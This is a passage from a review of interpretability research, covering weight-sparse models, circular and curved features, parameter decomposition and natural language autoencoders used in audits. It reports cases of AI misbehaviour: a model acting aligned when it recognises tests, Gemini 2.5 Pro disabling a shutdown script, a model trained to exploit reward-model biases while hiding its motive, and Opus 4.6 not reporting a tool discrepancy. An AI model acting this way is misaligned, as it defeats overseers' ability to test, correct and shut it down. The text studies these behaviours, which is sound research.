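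He and his colleagues would rather use sparse models to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and used the bridges to apply the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. They suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important subject, such as deception. The circuits for such a subject could be far larger, though. In a comment on Leo Gao's 2025 forum post about the work, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve more than two neurons and two attention channels.

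Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights on each token, a kind of sparsity that takes less compute. Gao and colleagues suspect that this could also reduce the mixing of meanings within units, and would like to combine it with sparse weights. But almost all the weights inside each expert are still nonzero, so routing alone does not reduce the number of connections to trace for each neuron.

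### Checking the sparse circuits

An independent replication, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), raised doubts about how Gao and colleagues had found their circuits. Drori trained sparse and ordinary models on simple English stories. The sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks and a less consistent advantage on the third.

Drori then invented a nonsense task, in which the model should continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that was right over 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 units. Because the search can find a circuit for behaviour the model never learned, it may also misdescribe the model's real behaviour.

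A second test used sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, where a model could also succeed by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. Many of the circuits did this, and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those same-gender sentences, so it must have been using another method.

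Drori blames the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Drori also set the unused units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. In hindsight, Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits. This criticism applies less to the bracket experiment, because Gao and colleagues confirmed its prediction on the full model.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by examining single weights across ordinary text. They set one weight to zero, noted where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where a rule applied. A good rule had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance there and at most 25% everywhere else, and to hold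 up on ten fresh samples of text. These are the shares of nonzero weights with such a rule:

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model, same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison. In them, sparsity makes a single weight about six times as likely to have a short description, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have none. The true share without one may be lower, because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens and not to ideas such as "refers to a person".

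Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also examined a neuron that fires on numbers. It has nine incoming weights, and different ones matter for numbers of one, two and three digits. "Detects numbers" is a fair label for the neuron, but an engineer who wanted to edit how the model handles three-digit numbers would need to know which weights matter for them.

### Whether single meaning costs ability

The designs above seem to need anywhere from no extra compute to a thousand times the usual amount to make units readable. Some researchers have asked the more basic question of whether monosemantic neurons themselves help or harm a model.

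Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, proposed that large models perform well partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. They started from an experiment in which switching off a neuron for French harmed a model of 70 million parameters more than one of 6.9 billion. But the larger model may have had other single-meaning neurons for French that could take over.

They then suppressed monosemantic neurons during training. To find these neurons quickly, they divided the squared distance of an activation from the neuron's average by the variance. If a neuron averages 1 with a variance of 4, an activation of 7 scores (7 − 1)² / 4 = 9. A neuron that fires rarely and strongly gets a high score, even if it fires for both Korean text and HTTP requests.

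The improvements were small. The average score of BERT, a language model from 2018, rose from 79.6 to 80.5 on a standard set of tests, and an image model improved from 85.1% to 85.2%. A simpler method of suppression also raised BERT's score slightly, to 79.8, even though the researchers' measurements showed that it makes neurons *more* monosemantic. Some of the benefit may therefore come from disturbing the neurons during training, regardless of how this affects their meanings. Wang and colleagues expected larger gains from using their method throughout training, but they tried this only on a small model that forecasts rainfall.

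In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity* (June 2024), Yan, Xiang and colleagues argued that training should encourage monosemanticity. They first rejected the claim that larger models are less monosemantic. By one indirect measure, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters is more monosemantic than one with 6.9 billion, but the model with 1 billion is less so than the one with 1.4 billion. Within a single model, they found that training on human preferences between answers raised their measures of monosemanticity, especially in early layers. When they added a penalty that pushes activation vectors for different inputs further apart, the model learned the preferences better.

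The measure is again the weak point. Yan and colleagues treat dissimilar activation vectors as a sign of monosemantic neurons, but the vectors can be dissimilar even when a neuron responds to unrelated inputs. In the invented layer of three neurons, the vectors for a contract and a recipe are at right angles, so they count as completely decorrelated, yet the first neuron fires on both.

Zhang and colleagues also reported in 2024 that monosemantic features make models more robust. That would give developers a reason to want such features even if they didn't care about interpretability. But the benefit might not require single-meaning neurons, since the invented layer has single-meaning features too.

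## Fourth view: single-meaning units are the wrong target

Supporters of the first three views disagree about where to find single-meaning units, or how to make them, but all think they are worth having. Supporters of the fourth view doubt this, for different reasons. Some think certain concepts fill a plane or a curve, which no single direction can capture. Others look for a network's working parts in its weights. A third group thinks auditors can do useful work without splitting the model into parts.

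### Seven days on a circle

A list of separate directions can leave out how related concepts are arranged, such as the repeating order of the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE latents with similar directions and rebuilt a model's activations from one group at a time. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the activations rebuilt from one group formed a circle with the seven days in calendar order. Another group produced a similar circle for the months.

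If Monday is day 0, day number *α* has the coordinates (cos 2π*α*/7, sin 2π*α*/7):

| Day | Position on the circle |
|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) |

Going forward two days means turning by two-sevenths of a circle, which takes any point (*x*, *y*) to

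(−0.22*x* − 0.97*y*, 0.97*x* − 0.22*y*)

Monday's (1, 0) becomes (−0.22, 0.97), which is Wednesday. Apart from rounding, Saturday's (−0.22, −0.97) becomes (1, 0), which is Monday. The same rule works for every starting day and needs no special case for the end of the week.

If a dictionary has one latent per day, an auditor can learn that the Saturday latent is active, but the seven labels don't show that Saturday is next to Sunday. To describe day arithmetic with these latents, the auditor would need a table with 49 entries, one for each combination of a starting day and a step from one to seven. A single direction for "day of the week" would not help either, because Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62 on the first coordinate.

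Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be separate features because they can vary independently. Dog breeds could be separate features because only one applies at a time. A circle can't be split in either way because its two coordinates constrain each other.

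To test whether models use the circle, the researchers gave them 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 correctly. The researchers then moved the activation on the word "Monday" to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation, so the model uses the circle to identify the starting day. The experiment doesn't show whether the model finds the answer by rotating around the circle. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 prompts correctly.

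Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, does not add months by rotating around a circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked it which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the part of the activation that holds this sum into an unrelated addition problem, the model often answered 14. Copying sums of 3 and 15 produced different answers, although both stand for March and would be the same point on a circle of months.

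This weakens the best-known example, but the explanation still needs shapes, because the model stores the sum on several other circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, for instance, 4, 14 and 24 share a point. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer, divided into groups that each compute the sum for one period. So the neurons have identifiable functions, as the second view would predict, but describing those functions requires the circles.

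The circle of days is also less continuous than it looks. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that clock times shift the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Moving the activation along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted, and no activations from ordinary text fell in the gaps between days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. One latent per day therefore describes the states well but leaves out their arrangement.

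### A curve for counting characters

A stronger case for shapes comes from a task that requires tracking a quantity with many values. In text with lines of limited width, a model must determine whether the next word will fit. It receives tokens, not letters, so it has to count the characters since the last line break, infer the line width from earlier lines and compare the two. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

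The model's activations, averaged for each count from 1 to 150, form a twisting curve that lies almost entirely within six dimensions. Replacing one count's average with another's within those six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

The character count and the line width would be hard to compare if each were stored as a distance along a single direction. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products, which here would amount to multiplying the two numbers. A line with 20 characters and room for 150 would score 3,000, while a line with 48 characters and room for 50 would score 2,400, even though only the second is nearly full. The count and width lie on curves instead, so the head can rotate one curve to line up each count with a slightly larger width. The score is then high only near the end of a line. Several heads do this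 with different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left.

Storing 150 counts along one direction would also mean either crowding them together or spreading them over an enormous range of activations. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart without such a range. A linear probe still predicts the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), so a successful probe doesn't show that the model stores a quantity along one direction.

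Defenders of extracted features can answer this objection well, largely with evidence from the same study. Ten latents together cover the curve. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65, and the two or three active at any moment locate the count well. Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. They first tried to study the task without latents and made little progress, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They found the curve through the latents. Describing a shape directly also takes a lot of researchers' time and is hardest when nobody knows which quantity to look for.

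Still, describing one mechanism in latents breaks it into many pieces and interactions, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) confirms that latents can cover a curved shape, but finds that they often split it into scattered local detectors. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found latents that track position, but their automatic labels often left out their role in counting, so an auditor who read the labels one at a time could miss that the model counts.

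### Mixed neurons without superposition

Circles and curves extend the idea of a feature from a line to a plane or a slightly larger space. Other possibilities depart further from it. Lawrence Chan, a researcher and grant-maker, lists three ways for neurons to be polysemantic without superposition:

- **The features don't line up with the neurons.** The invented layer that mixed law with cooking is one case, and multiplication is another. To multiply *x* by *y*, a network can compute (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4. With *x* = 3 and *y* = 2, that is 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. A neuron that helps with the first term responds to both numbers.
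- **The representation is not linear.** The size of an activation vector may affect its meaning as well as its direction. In InceptionV1, multiplying one layer's activations by a constant can change what the image means to later layers.
- **There are no features to find.** A network that memorises eight unrelated facts could number them in binary with three neurons. Each neuron would fire on four facts that have nothing in common, because a single binary digit says nothing by itself.

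In the first case, researchers can keep looking for single-meaning directions and only need better axes. In the other two, a dictionary of directions would describe the network poorly. But Chan cites strong evidence that networks represent much of their information linearly, and he doubts training would produce the extreme versions of the binary code that theorists have constructed. He offers no demonstration of any of the three cases in a real language model, and he thinks superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity researchers see.

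### Mechanisms in the weights

Activations show what a network computed on one input, while its weights determine what it would compute on any input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training stores mechanisms in the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. SAEs and transcoders imitate a network's activations with separate functions. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes it hard to trace an explanation back to particular weights, and so to edit those weights predictably.

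Parameter decomposition splits the weights into parts. A small matrix shows the idea:

| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 2 | 1 |
| Second output | 0 | 1 |

This matrix is the sum of two simpler ones. The first multiplies the first input by (2, 0), and the second multiplies the second input by (1, 1). For the input (3, 0), the output is (6, 0), which comes entirely from the first matrix. For (0, 3), the output is (3, 3), which comes entirely from the second.

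The matrix could be split in other ways. For example, one part could read the sum of the inputs and add (1.5, 0.5), and the other could read their difference and add (0.5, −0.5). The total is the same, but (3, 0) and (0, 3) now each need both parts. If these are typical inputs, the original split is better because it needs only one part for each.

The method that Bushnaq and colleagues use, adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, searches for such splits in a whole network:

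1. Write every weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, called subcomponents. Each reads one direction and writes one direction. There can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can also describe features in superposition. A correction term makes the total exactly equal to the original weights.
2. Train a second network to estimate, for each token, how important each subcomponent is to the output, from 0 to 1.
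3. Run the model with the unimportant subcomponents weakened or removed, and compare its output with the original. Choose some of the removals at random and others deliberately to do as much damage as possible.
4. Adjust the subcomponents and the estimates so that the output changes little, few subcomponents are important on any token, and each is important as rarely as possible.

The deliberate damage guards against a misleading result. For example, if one subcomponent adds 5 to a number and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so they seem irrelevant. But removing only one changes the output, so VPD has to count both as important.

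The first version of the method, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the method more reliable and reduced the compute it needed, but removed parts only at random and tested it on toy models. VPD works on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It found about 10,000 active subcomponents in the model's 24 weight matrices, and about 205 of these subcomponents matter on an average token.

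Bushnaq and colleagues find these subcomponents about as interpretable as transcoder latents, and less prone to splitting one concept into many. They are most useful in the attention layers, where SAEs and transcoders have struggled. A single subcomponent can span several attention heads that perform one function together. One pair of subcomponents detects "it" followed by a form of "to be". The researchers also traced how the model closes brackets, and changed how it predicts emoticons by manually editing its weights.

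*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". That still has to be shown, since the paper's model is slightly smaller than Pythia-70M, on which Cunningham and colleagues tried SAEs in 2023. The researchers are also unsure whether their measure of simplicity is the best one, and a different measure could favour a different decomposition.

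A supporter of single-meaning units could accept all of this. The researchers still judge a subcomponent partly by whether it is active in texts with something in common, so they have changed the unit more than the standard for judging it. They also require that the parts add up to the real network and that the explanation survive deliberate attempts to break it. Both requirements would help an auditor who has to rule something out.

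### Doing without a complete account

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. Its post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, argues that partial understanding has already helped with safety, while nearly complete understanding remains far out of reach. The post recommends that researchers pick a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how well they reconstructed activations. It came to doubt that it could learn what SAEs were good for by reducing an error that remained substantial.

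Its main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in tests that had revealed it in earlier models. The model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, it showed misaligned behaviour in about 8% of cases. They needed only one direction to do this, not a list of everything the model represents.

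In another example, the DeepMind team investigated a model's behaviour without needing access to its activations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When the team stated clearly in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

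The Sonnet example also shows why the meaning of a direction can still matter. The team's post mentions that the direction for being tested might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doesn't believe this happened, but ruling it out requires knowing whether the direction has one meaning, at least for the purposes of the test.

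Critics of the pragmatic approach worry that it will miss important discoveries. One commenter on the post argued that nobody can predict the practical use of the most important breakthroughs, and that Newton or Darwin would have done badly if they had considered only plans likely to be useful within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that judging work against simple baselines will favour work that improves scores over work that produces understanding. The DeepMind team replies that a task can itself test understanding, such as having researchers predict how a change in the prompt will affect the model. The team also wants some of the field to continue basic research, though team members disagree about how much.

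The post answers the question "Aren't You Just Giving Up?" with "Maybe?" and concedes that the team is giving up on complete reverse-engineering. This matters little for finding one particular problem, but ruling out a hidden objective was supposed to depend on a complete list, and the team offers no substitute for one.

### Descriptions in place of units

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a newer way to read activations without giving each unit a meaning. Like an SAE, it learns by rebuilding activation vectors, but it passes them through ordinary text instead of latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train it as follows:

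1. Take an activation vector from the residual stream of the model under study, at a middle or late layer.
2. Give it to a copy of the model, the verbalizer, in the place where a token would normally go. The verbalizer writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give only the description to another copy, the reconstructor, which outputs a vector.
4. Measure the squared distance between this vector and the original.
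5. Train the reconstructor to reduce the distance. Train the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to a good reconstruction.

Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first train both on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5. The reconstructions then explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations, where 0% means always guessing the average and 100% means a perfect reconstruction. Full training raises this to 60–80%.

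The training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early runs without the preparation, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To check for a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

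The descriptions also give some information about what the model will do. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. In about half of the attempts, the model changed its rhyme as intended.

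### What NLAs found in audits

Anthropic used NLAs to check Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA descriptions showed it treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian, so the researchers suspected the training data. There they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

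NLAs also detected suspicions of being tested that the model did not express. The researchers used the NLA to describe 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of responses, and in seven of those ten, no response mentioned being tested. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. But the percentages don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested, and in a blackmail test the NLA detected fewer cases than the model stated openly.

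The most direct comparison with SAEs used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. Its makers had trained it on invented research about the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It learned to exploit these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. An AI agent then had to find the cause of this behavior. With an NLA, the agent could find it without seeing the training data. An SAE trained on the same general text did not reliably help, as it had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the chocolate to the other odd habits.

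This favours descriptions over a fixed list of units, with some qualifications. The NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained the invented research. An NLA at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the underlying motive. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found, and they gave no benefit when the agent could search the early training data, where the invented research was easy to find.

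### Errors in the descriptions

NLAs often produce made-up claims. One NLA, given a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true. During training, the share of false claims did not fall and the writing got worse.

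Researchers can check an NLA's claims about a text by reading the text, but they can't check its claims about the model's thoughts this way, and those are what an auditor most wants to know about. The verbalizer is a language model and could infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. Researchers also can't tell which part of the activation led to a given sentence. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* gives both problems as reasons why NLAs fail as a way of understanding models. NLAs also take too much compute to run on everything. They produce about 500 tokens of description for each token read, which makes them impractical for transcripts of more than about 10,000 tokens.

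Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use NLAs to suggest explanations and other methods to test them. In one case, a calculation tool had been rigged to return 492 when the correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. To check, the researchers traced the computation with extracted features and found that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question.

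## What counts as one meaning, and how it is measured

The standard for a single meaning changed between the 2023 human ratings and Cammarata's 90% figure, as did the models and the tools. Tigges and colleagues point out that whether a neuron counts as monosemantic can depend on what one considers a single concept.

Researchers apply four tests of single meaning and do not always keep them apart:

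- Inputs: the texts that activate the unit have something in common.
- Effects: the unit changes the model's output in the same way each time.
- Role: the network uses the unit for one purpose, so similar earlier units drive it and similar later units use it.
- Description: a short description lets someone predict when the unit will fire on new text.

A neuron can hardly fail the simplest form of the effects test. It only ever adds a multiple of one fixed vector, so its direct effect can vary only in size and sign. Shone and Dunlap therefore treat it as a steering vector that the context activates. Even the mixed neuron that Bricken and colleagues described would pass. The test becomes hard to pass only when researchers also check whether the vector promotes one concept, or whether later layers respond to it in the same way on different texts.

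### Three awkward cases

Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron, which adds that name for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, sits in layer 28 of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B. Anyone comparing the inputs would see computer security and scripture and call the neuron polysemantic. Anyone comparing the effects would see the same name twice. (The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its vector. A researcher who ignored the sign would get the effect backwards.)

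The role test could find either one meaning or two. Units for hacking presumably activate the neuron in one case and units for the Bible in the other, but the few remaining layers may use the neuron's output in the same way. "The next word is John" is a short description that covers both cases, although the neuron's automated description didn't include it.

It is debatable whether "John" is one meaning here, since a piece of software and an evangelist share little besides the name. Someone who wants to predict the next word can safely treat the neuron as having one meaning, but an auditor who took its activation as a sign that the model was representing the Bible would be wrong whenever the subject was passwords.

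Cammarata's example is a neuron for the *Titanic* that also seemed to have several unrelated jobs. In many of these other cases, the next word turned out to be "boat". The audit tool had missed the connection because it used only the preceding text, and in a sentence such as "We spent the afternoon on a rented", the words so far don't mention a boat. Cammarata reports that apparently unrelated jobs almost always have an explanation of this kind when his team looks closely. He may well be right, but a researcher who can search both before and after the token has more chances to find a connection, including an accidental one, so the explanation, like any other, needs to be checked on new text.

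He also mentions closely related idioms in two languages. Suppose a neuron fires on the English "kill two birds with one stone" and on the French "faire d'une pierre deux coups". These inputs have similar meanings but share no words. If the neuron helps to complete each idiom, it also contributes to different last words, "stone" in English and "coups" in French. The neuron then passes the inputs test and arguably fails the effects test, whereas the John neuron does the opposite. Cammarata thinks such choices matter little, but they make it hard to compare his 90% with anyone else's figure.

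### Describe, simulate, score

Language models have made the description test the easiest of the four to run on large numbers of units. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced a method that became the template for automated interpretation, and Cunningham and colleagues later applied it to SAE latents. One model describes the unit, and a second uses only that description to predict the unit's activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

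Suppose a neuron responds to places in Colorado, and two candidate descriptions compete:

| | We | drove | from | Denver | to | Boulder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Predicted from "places in Colorado" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Predicted from "American cities" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Both descriptions score 0.99. But on "We flew from Boston to Denver", the neuron fires only on "Denver", so the Colorado description scores 1, while the other wrongly predicts activity on "Boston" and drops to 0.63. The score therefore depends on whether the test passages include near misses such as "Boston". An agent that can write its own test sentences has an advantage because it can include near misses deliberately.

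Bills and colleagues published descriptions for every neuron in GPT-2 and called them imperfect. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) put them to two harder tests. The first checked whether a neuron fires on all the texts that refer to the concept in its description, and on no others. The second used interventions on the neuron to check whether the concept affects the model's output through it. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates and little or no causal effect. A description can therefore score well on correlation and still fail both a strict test of inputs and a test of effects.

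*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses two tasks that take less compute than predicting a unit's activation on every token. In detection, the judge model reads whole passages and decides which of them activate the unit. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones that activate the unit. For a latent that responds to the tight end, a position in American football, the judge should accept a passage with "tight end" marked and reject one with "about" and "men" marked.

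The simplest detection score is the share of correct answers. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the version in SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs, as

score = (1/*M*) × (number of passages where *ŷ* = *y*)

where *M* is the number of passages, *y* is 1 if the latent fires and 0 if it doesn't, and *ŷ* is the judge's answer. Others report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the judge rates a random firing passage above a random silent one.

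*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses detection to compare models. For each of 100 random neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from the strongest examples, then predicted whether the neuron fired on each of 20 new passages. The neuron fired on half of them, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. GPT-4o-mini was right 87% of the time for a transformer that allows only the most active neurons to fire, compared with 61% for an ordinary transformer with the same loss and 67% for one of the same width. Comparisons within one study are useful because the rest of the test stays the same. Between studies, the choice of judge, prompt and examples can affect scores more than the differences researchers care about. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that such choices account for most of the variation in scores.

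### When a unit rarely fires

The 95% detection accuracy that Tigges and colleagues report sounds nearly perfect, but its practical meaning depends on how often a neuron fires. Suppose a unit fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both firing and silent passages. Among 100,000 passages, the results are:

| | Unit fires | Unit is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
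| Judge predicts firing | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Judge predicts silence | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The unit fires in only 95 of the 5,090 flagged passages, or about 2%. For half of its flags to be correct, the judge would have to cut its false alarms from 5% of the passages where the unit doesn't fire to about 0.1%.

A test with equal numbers of firing and silent passages hides this problem, and so does the AUC, which ignores how common each kind of passage is. Small samples make the problem even harder to detect. A judge with a 5% false-alarm rate will classify ten silent passages without a mistake 60% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 silent passages without an error. That is too many to run for each of a million latents, but an auditor could do it for the few that matter most.

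An auditor often reasons in the other direction, from an active unit to the content of the text. The same description does much better at this, because it fits 95 of the 100 passages in which the unit fires. It is less reliable for predicting what the unit will do on text that nobody has run through the model, which a guarantee about future behaviour requires.

### Strong examples and faint ones

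Most descriptions of a unit begin with the passages that activate it most strongly, but those passages can mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that a unit's strongest examples could suggest one clear concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. They attributed this illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the data, since common text collections cover only a narrow part of English. For example, a collection of news reports might contain hundreds of sentences about court cases that activate a unit, but none of the other kinds of text that would also activate it. The researchers advised testing on several datasets.

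Strong examples also give little information about the rest of a unit's activation range. When Cunningham and colleagues scored their descriptions on random passages alone, rather than a mix of strong and random ones, the scores fell significantly. SAE latents still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers. The researchers think the random-only comparison probably understates that lead, because a latent active on fewer tokens gives the judge less to predict. A compromise is to choose passages that activate the unit at levels across its whole range. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses 50 such passages, drawn from ten levels of activation, and adds 50 random ones.

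Researchers don't agree on what counts as a faint activation. Some rank all of a neuron's activations and keep a top percentage, while others keep everything above some fraction of the maximum. If a neuron fires strongly on 100 tokens out of a million and faintly on many others, the top 3% contains 30,000 tokens, 99.7% of them faint. A cut-off at half the maximum would leave only the 100 strong ones. A rater who saw the first sample could conclude that the neuron responds to dozens of things, while a rater who saw the second could conclude that it has a single meaning.

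Cammarata prefers to judge each neuron over its own range of activations instead of applying one standard to all. In his experience, a neuron's weak activations are mostly on things related to its main subject. The *Titanic* neuron fires weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump fires weakly on MAGA hats and on people connected with him. If this is typical, weak activations make a neuron's meaning less precise without adding a second one. But a flexible threshold also lets a researcher set the cutoff wherever the neuron still appears to have one meaning.

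### Networks with random weights

If a method finds readable units in a network that has learned nothing, its success on a trained network proves less. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In some copies, each weight matrix kept the mean and variance of the original but lost the pattern of its numbers. As a control, the researchers fed the trained model fresh noise in place of every token, so that a repeated word had a different input each time.

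Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each SAE and performed the fuzzing test. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, which fits the earlier result of Bricken and colleagues, who could distinguish the latents of a trained one-layer model from those of a shuffled copy.

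The judge may have been right about the random networks. A random network still gives the word "file" a different vector from the word "nature", so an SAE can learn a latent that fires only on "file". This latent passes the inputs test and has a perfect short description, but its one meaning comes from the text rather than the network's training. Méloux and colleagues class this kind of error as a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim.

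Trained networks do differ on other measures. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on a given token. If all of it falls on "file", *H* is 0. If it falls equally on eight different words, *H* is 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random ones it was usually lower, and latents did not become more complex in later layers. Entropy can't replace the other tests, however. A latent that fires on eight unrelated words also scores 3, and the noise control had consistently high entropy although its latents meant nothing.

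Evidence from chess supports the same interpretation. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in transformers trained on chess games than in random transformers. In ordinary text, a single token often carries a concept by itself, whereas a network has to compute a knight fork (one knight attacking two pieces at once) from the whole position.

Méloux and colleagues want comparisons with random networks to become routine. They ran 300 film-review sentences through a BERT with random weights and checked whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with positive or negative sentiment. Some correlations passed the usual 5% threshold for significance. About one in 20 such comparisons will pass by luck, and a standard statistical correction deals with that. But a probe trained on the random activations also predicted sentiment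 better than chance, because random activations still preserve information about the words, and correcting for luck doesn't remove this effect. Researchers can address this by comparing the trained model with the random network instead of with chance. If a probe is right 80% of the time on the trained model and 70% on the random one, training accounts for only ten of the thirty points above chance. Researchers can also randomise one block of layers to find out where in the network a unit acquired its meaning, or use a partly trained copy to find out when in training it did.

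### Scores for monosemanticity

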